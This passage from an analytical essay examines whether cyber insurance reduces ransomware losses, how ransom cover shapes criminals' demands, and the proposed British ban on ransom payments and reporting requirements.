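| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| Below $10 million | 5–10% |

Estimates of how many businesses have cyber insurance vary with the definition. A British government survey in 2022 found that 43% had some form of it, including cover within a broader policy. But if only 10% of small firms are insured, and insurers' demands halve successful attacks on those firms, successful attacks on small firms as a whole fall by just 5%, assuming that insured and uninsured firms started with the same risk. The benefit would be even smaller if criminals moved on to uninsured targets.

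The smallest customers may also face few security demands. A security specialist told Mott and colleagues that if a business with £500,000 in revenue paid £1,500 for a policy, its insurer might find it cheaper to send a new laptop after an attack than to do much else. Small firms often have the least security expertise and could gain the most from an insurer's advice, but their premiums leave little money to cover it.

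### Do the best insurers prevent more losses?

Trout and colleagues argue that differences between cyber insurers are evidence that insurers can reduce harm, though they acknowledge that most scholars doubt it. Using regulators' data on the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, they compare the quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The lowest quarter averaged 29% between 2018 and 2024. The gap was 53 percentage points in 2019 and widened to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware surged. They take this to suggest that careful underwriting and help with prevention lead to fewer and smaller claims.

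The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an equal percentage rise in claims at every insurer would also produce it. If one insurer has a loss ratio of 20% and another 73%, the gap is 53 points. If claims then rise by 40% at both and premiums stay the same, the ratios become 28% and about 102%, and the gap grows to 74 points, though neither insurer has become better at prevention relative to the other. A rise of this size is plausible, since the loss ratio for American stand-alone policies rose by more than 50% between 2019 and 2020.

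Luck can also produce a large gap between the best and worst quarters of 20 insurers, since each quarter contains only five. Suppose all 20 were equally careful, with an expected loss ratio of 70%, and chance spread their results around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points. The five lowest loss ratios would still be about 73 points below the five highest on average. A single $10 million claim adds 20 points to the ratio of an insurer that earns $50 million in premiums, so swings of this kind are possible, at least for the smaller groups.

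Price and client mix also affect loss ratios. An insurer that charges twice as much for the same risks has half the loss ratio. One that avoids hospitals and local governments may have fewer claims without making any customer safer. Trout and colleagues may be right that accurate pricing alone cannot explain the differences, but their explanation includes disciplined risk selection, which can simply leave risky firms to another insurer or with no insurance.

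They also point to Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with extensive prevention services and report low loss ratios. Two successful companies don't establish that these services reduce losses, though they are a reasonable place to look for an effect. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had among the lowest loss ratios for years and fewer attacks per policy than rivals with similar customers.

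Trout and colleagues also want insurers to help control the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They suggest that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had insisted on minimum requirements earlier, MFA might have spread sooner and reduced the ransomware surge. For AI, they propose shared incident data, common standards and repeated technical tests in place of annual questionnaires. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in such a market, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. Sceptics can cite the same history, along with Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that insurers must achieve better results than there would be without insurance. Cyber insurers had more than two decades of experience and a familiar list of controls, but they still have little proof that their demands reduced losses.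 AI insurers would start with less data on a technology that changes faster, and even Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle to control its use by criminals.

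## Ransom payments and the incentives insurance gives to criminals

A ransom payment changes what criminals do, because it rewards one attack and helps to fund the next. Insurance that makes victims more willing to pay, or lets them pay more, therefore creates third-party moral hazard. Security requirements such as better passwords change what policyholders do, but they do not solve this problem.

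### Why paying can be the cheapest choice

The Lansing utility's $25,000 ransom was about 1% of the $2.4 million the attack eventually cost. Negotiating the ransom down by half would have saved $12,500, but if the delay had raised the other costs by just 1%, it would have added about $24,000. An insurer facing losses like these had good reason to speed up recovery and almost no reason to haggle over the ransom.

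The same logic can hold for a large ransom. In May 2021 intruders entered Colonial Pipeline's network using the password to a dormant employee account. Executives shut down operations after receiving the ransom demand, and within days fuel was running short in the eastern United States. The chief executive felt he had no choice but to pay $4.4 million in Bitcoin, less than a third of Colonial's $15 million cyber insurance cover. The FBI later recovered about half of the Bitcoin, but only because the criminals had made a mistake.

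Suppose a firm can buy a decryption key for $1 million or rebuild its systems for $3 million. If its insurer covers either cost, paying the ransom saves the insurer $2 million, so the insurer has no reason to object. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London who studied kidnapping and art theft before ransomware, uses the same three-to-one ratio in The International Risk Podcast's *Inside the Ransomware Economy* to explain why victims pay.

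Neither the firm nor the insurer has to consider the cost to everyone else. Shortland cites estimates that ransomware caused about $75 billion in losses in 2025, while the gangs collected about $900 million. That is roughly $83 of damage for every dollar of ransom. If the firm's $1 million payment led to 3% of that average damage, other victims would lose about $2.5 million, more than the payment saved. Nobody knows the real percentage, and an average is a poor guide to the effect of one more payment, but even a small percentage would be enough to leave society worse off.

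Some of those later victims may be the insurer's own customers. But an insurer with 5% of the market could expect to bear only about $125,000 of the $2.5 million, even if every later victim had insurance, while refusing to pay would cost it $2 million now.

### How kidnap insurers held ransoms down

Kidnap-and-ransom insurers had the same problem and dealt with it much better. In the late 1970s, insurers at Lloyd's of London developed a procedure of advising customers on security, keeping the insurance secret and sending professional negotiators to handle any kidnapping. The negotiators bargained slowly. Kidnappers have to hide, guard and feed a hostage, so a long negotiation reduces their profit, and most make little or none.

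This ransom discipline depended on cooperation between insurers. Kidnap insurers follow shared norms and avoid competing on terms that would destabilise the market, according to RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland wrote with two colleagues in 2023 after a workshop with 25 kidnap and ransomware specialists. Cyber insurers had no such agreement, even on what counted as good negotiating practice.

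Lloyd's insurers tried to apply the kidnap approach to computers by selling cyber extensions to kidnap policies. American cyber insurance had developed to cover liability for leaked data, so insurers put privacy lawyers in charge of the response, and the cheapest course was usually to settle quickly and privately. Ransoms were in the hundreds or thousands of dollars, so it made little sense to interrupt a business for weeks to bargain. By 2009, when Chubb, a leading kidnap insurer, added extortion cover to its cyber policy, the liability approach had prevailed in the United States.

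Shortland and a co-author reconstructed this history partly from 25 unscripted interviews, the same ones in which underwriters doubted that the MFA requirement would last. Fifteen interviewees worked in insurance and the rest in law, security and policy. Because they spoke anonymously, outsiders can't check what they said, but the scholars compared their recollections with trade publications.

They conclude that insurance serves business before security. Customers buy cover so that they can get on with their business, and insurers are in business to sell it. Both care about preventing losses, but only as a means of doing business. After an attack, customers want to reopen quickly, and insurers became good at helping them do so.

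Early ransomware often destroyed files that the victim had paid to recover. Response firms began sharing information about which gangs supplied working keys, which rewarded the more reliable criminals and gave gangs a reason to improve their software and even their customer service. Shortland says in *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (King's College London, 2026) that cyber insurance encourages hackers to "do ransomware better". *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) cites one recovery firm that reported by 2021 that 99% of its clients who paid had received a key. Working keys helped those victims but also gave later victims more reason to pay.

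Shortland's 2026 book, titled *We Know You Can Pay a Million* in Britain and *Dark Screens* in the United States, extends the account from insurers to the whole criminal trade. According to King's College London's *New book sheds light on murky world of cybercrime* (2025), it draws on hundreds of interviews, including some with hackers and ransom negotiators. She gives more attention to governments that shelter gangs and to the everyday decisions about passwords and backups that make organisations "willing victims".

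In the podcast, she also explains why a gang's reputation has limited value. After one gang received a $22 million ransom from an American healthcare company, its leaders kept the money instead of paying the affiliate who had broken in, then returned under a new name. Gangs also misjudge their victims. One demanded 80 million from Royal Mail because it believed it had compromised the whole British postal system, but it had hit a parcel centre at Heathrow, and the negotiation produced no agreement.

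### Where the kidnap comparison fails

The specialists at the 2023 workshop agreed that kidnap negotiations could not serve as a model for ransomware negotiations. One difference is that delay in a ransomware case mainly hurts the victim, who loses income every day, while the gang has no hostage to feed and can run several extortions at once through its chat platform. Still, a director at a recovery firm told MacColl and colleagues that victims become less likely to pay if they can put off the decision for even a few days.

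Victims also have a harder time keeping their finances and insurance secret. Intruders may spend days inside a network, reading the accounts and sometimes finding the insurance certificate, so they may be able to tell whether a negotiator who says the victim can't pay is telling the truth.

Double extortion causes the most serious problem. Unlike a kidnapper who has released a hostage, a gang that has been paid can keep a copy of the stolen data, and the victim has no way of checking. Paying doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators and the people affected, and it reportedly makes a second demand more likely. Victims often pay anyway. The meat company JBS paid $11 million in 2021 to protect its customers from "potential risk", although it said that no data had been compromised.

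An insurer that refuses a high ransom may therefore face a larger liability claim when the data appear online. Shortland and her co-author think governments will have to change these incentives before cyber insurers can bargain like kidnap insurers. They propose that victims report demands and payments to the government, and that firms which cooperate with law enforcement receive some protection from liability. A firm with less to fear from a leak could more easily refuse a high ransom. But people whose medical records leaked might find it harder to get compensation, and firms would have less reason to guard those records well.

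### Do insured victims pay more often, or pay more?

The charge that insurance fuels ransomware combines two claims. Insurance might make a victim more likely to pay, or it might raise the amount.

MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay ransoms. Almost all of their interviewees, even critics of the industry, said that insurers don't tell victims whether to pay. The best-known apparent counterexample is Lake City, Florida, where a spokesperson said in 2019 that the insurer had made the decision for the city. But someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the advice had come from the city's lawyer.

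Insurers often choose which lawyers and response firms a victim can use. Many policies require the insurer's consent before a ransom is paid, but one American broker had never seen an insurer disagree with a victim's decision to pay. Insurers describe payment as a last resort, but few policies define what a victim must try first. At least one response firm reportedly took a percentage of each ransom. MacColl and colleagues found no market-wide discipline over ransom payments.

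Their evidence comes from interviews, many with people who work for insurers or depend on them for business, not from a comparison of payment rates. They also acknowledge that insurance may have encouraged more payments in the past. One recovery specialist recalled a "wild west" a few years earlier, when companies paid even though they had other options.

Insurance can also make a victim less likely to pay. Cover for lost income gives a firm time to restore its systems, and a response team may find a free decryption key or a usable backup. This help matters most to small firms, since large ones often already have specialists on call.

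Victims now pay ransoms much less often. Among clients of the response firm Coveware, the share that paid fell from 76% in 2019 to 41% in 2022. Shortland put the share of breached organisations that pay at about 25% in 2026. These figures may not cover comparable victims, and better backups and police action probably explain part of the fall. If insurance does push victims towards paying, other factors have outweighed that effect.

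Criminals also care about the size of the payment. If the share of victims who pay falls from 76% to 25% but the average payment triples, a gang earns about as much per attack as before.

There is stronger evidence that insurance affects the size of the ransom, at least in some cases, than that it affects whom gangs attack. Gangs seldom seem to choose targets because they are insured. Most look for any network with a weak entry point, and criminals who sell access to networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue. MacColl and colleagues found only one public listing that mentioned insurance. But once inside a network, some gangs look for the victim's policy. In a leaked manual, the Conti gang told affiliates to search for files containing words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". The security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a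 stolen policy severely limited the victim's options. Revenue still appears to matter more than insurance when a gang sets a ransom.

The effect of insurance is hard to measure because large firms are more likely to be insured and would face large demands anyway. In 2023, Tom Meurs and colleagues studied attacks that Dutch victims had reported. *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) describes their work as a first attempt to test whether insured firms suffer more attacks and pay higher ransoms. Perdikakis shows theoretically that the answer depends on what the policy covers.

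In the model, a firm that refuses to pay suffers a loss of *b*. Its insurer pays *R* towards a ransom if the firm pays, or *L* towards its losses if it refuses. The firm accepts a demand only if the ransom minus *R* is no more than *b* minus *L*. The highest ransom it will accept is therefore *b* + *R* − *L*. Here is what that means for a firm that would lose $5 million by refusing and has enough cash to pay:

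| Type of policy | Ransom cover (*R*) | Cover if it refuses (*L*) | Highest ransom it accepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No insurance | $0 | $0 | $5 million |
| Ransom only | $3 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Both equally | $3 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Losses only | $0 | $4 million | $1 million |

Insurance that covers ransoms raises the amount an attacker can extract, while insurance that covers the losses from refusing to pay lowers it. If attackers can see the contract, the insurer has a reason to cover those losses in full. Attackers then earn no more than they could by selling or otherwise exploiting the stolen data.

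This seems to contradict the kidnap insurers' rule of secrecy. If attackers can't see the contract, they have to guess its terms, and the insurer can no longer lower their demands by offering more generous cover to firms that refuse to pay. Firms with plenty of cash do no worse than without insurance. But suppose the firm in the table has only $1 million. Without insurance, it can't pay more than that, however much it stands to lose. With $3 million of ransom cover, it can pay $4 million. In such cases, hidden insurance can increase criminals' revenue and leave firms worse off than if no one sold it. MacColl and colleagues note that small firms' policy limits tend to be much higher than their cash reserves, so small firms are the most likely to be in this position.

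The model doesn't justify publishing insurance policies. Its attackers make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, which rules out the slow bargaining that kidnap negotiators rely on. Real attackers who find a policy may also find that it includes generous ransom cover. Perdikakis also assumes that insured and uninsured firms are equally likely to be attacked, so the model can't show whether insurance draws more criminals into ransomware. It does suggest that critics should object to ransom cover rather than to cyber insurance as a whole.

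### Bans, reporting and insurers' conditions

A payment ban takes the decision whether to pay away from the victim. If criminals know that a hospital can't pay, they have no financial reason to demand a ransom from it. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

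Such a ban deters only attackers who know that it applies. The government will tell infrastructure operators that they are on its list but will not publish the list. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell who is on it. Suppose a gang attacks 100 organisations at random and a quarter pay. If the ban covers ten of them, and those ten would have paid at the same rate, the gang expects 22.5 payments instead of 25, a drop that would be unlikely to make it give up crime. An expert quoted in The Record expects criminals to ignore a targeted ban, which could leave infrastructure operators with a harder recovery and no fewer attacks.

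Criminals sometimes respond to political risk. After the Colonial attack brought pressure from the American government, Coveware observed gangs moving from the largest American companies to midsize ones. Gangs might learn to leave hospitals alone too, since an intruder can easily recognise a hospital once inside. But until they do, a payment ban would harm hospitals that are attacked and have no usable backups. The £90 million of support announced with the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, not hospitals. MacColl and colleagues do not support an outright ban and prefer to give victims more ways to recover without paying.

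Mandatory reporting is less drastic. Britain plans to require medium and large organisations to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and to report again after 28 days. Investigators would learn more about the gangs, and the government would know better how often victims pay. Only a little over 300 businesses reported attacks voluntarily through Britain's Report Fraud service in the past year.

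Reporting a payment after the event doesn't stop it, however. In January 2025 the Home Office consulted on a stronger system, under which victims outside the ban would have had to notify officials before paying. Officials could then have blocked payments to sanctioned criminals, which are already illegal. Respondents worried about delays and the burden on small businesses, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The December announcement did not mention this system, and Martin reports that victims will have to disclose payments only after making them.

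Australia already requires reports of ransom payments. In remarks published by Westminster Brief, an MP who wants a similar law in Britain called the Australian scheme successful so far. That is an advocate's opinion, and a reporting scheme can collect information successfully without reducing attacks.

Insurers can intervene before a ransom is paid. Some already reimburse a ransom only if the victim has notified law enforcement and cooperated with it. MacColl and colleagues want all insurers to require this, along with a sanctions check and written evidence that the victim has exhausted the alternatives. They also want insurers to hire only response firms with a record of avoiding payment. Victims could still pay in an emergency, but these conditions would make payment slower and less routine.

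Competition makes such conditions difficult to sustain, probably more so than the MFA requirement. MFA protects the firm that adopts it, whereas refusing to pay a ransom mostly protects others and may lose the firm weeks of income. Many customers would therefore prefer an insurer that pays promptly.

Perdikakis suggests that regulators limit how much of a ransom any insurer may cover. Insurers imposed similar sublimits in the hard market to protect their own finances. A legal cap would apply to all of them, so no insurer could win customers by covering more. The cap would not limit what victims pay with their own money, so a firm facing ruin might still pay everything it had.
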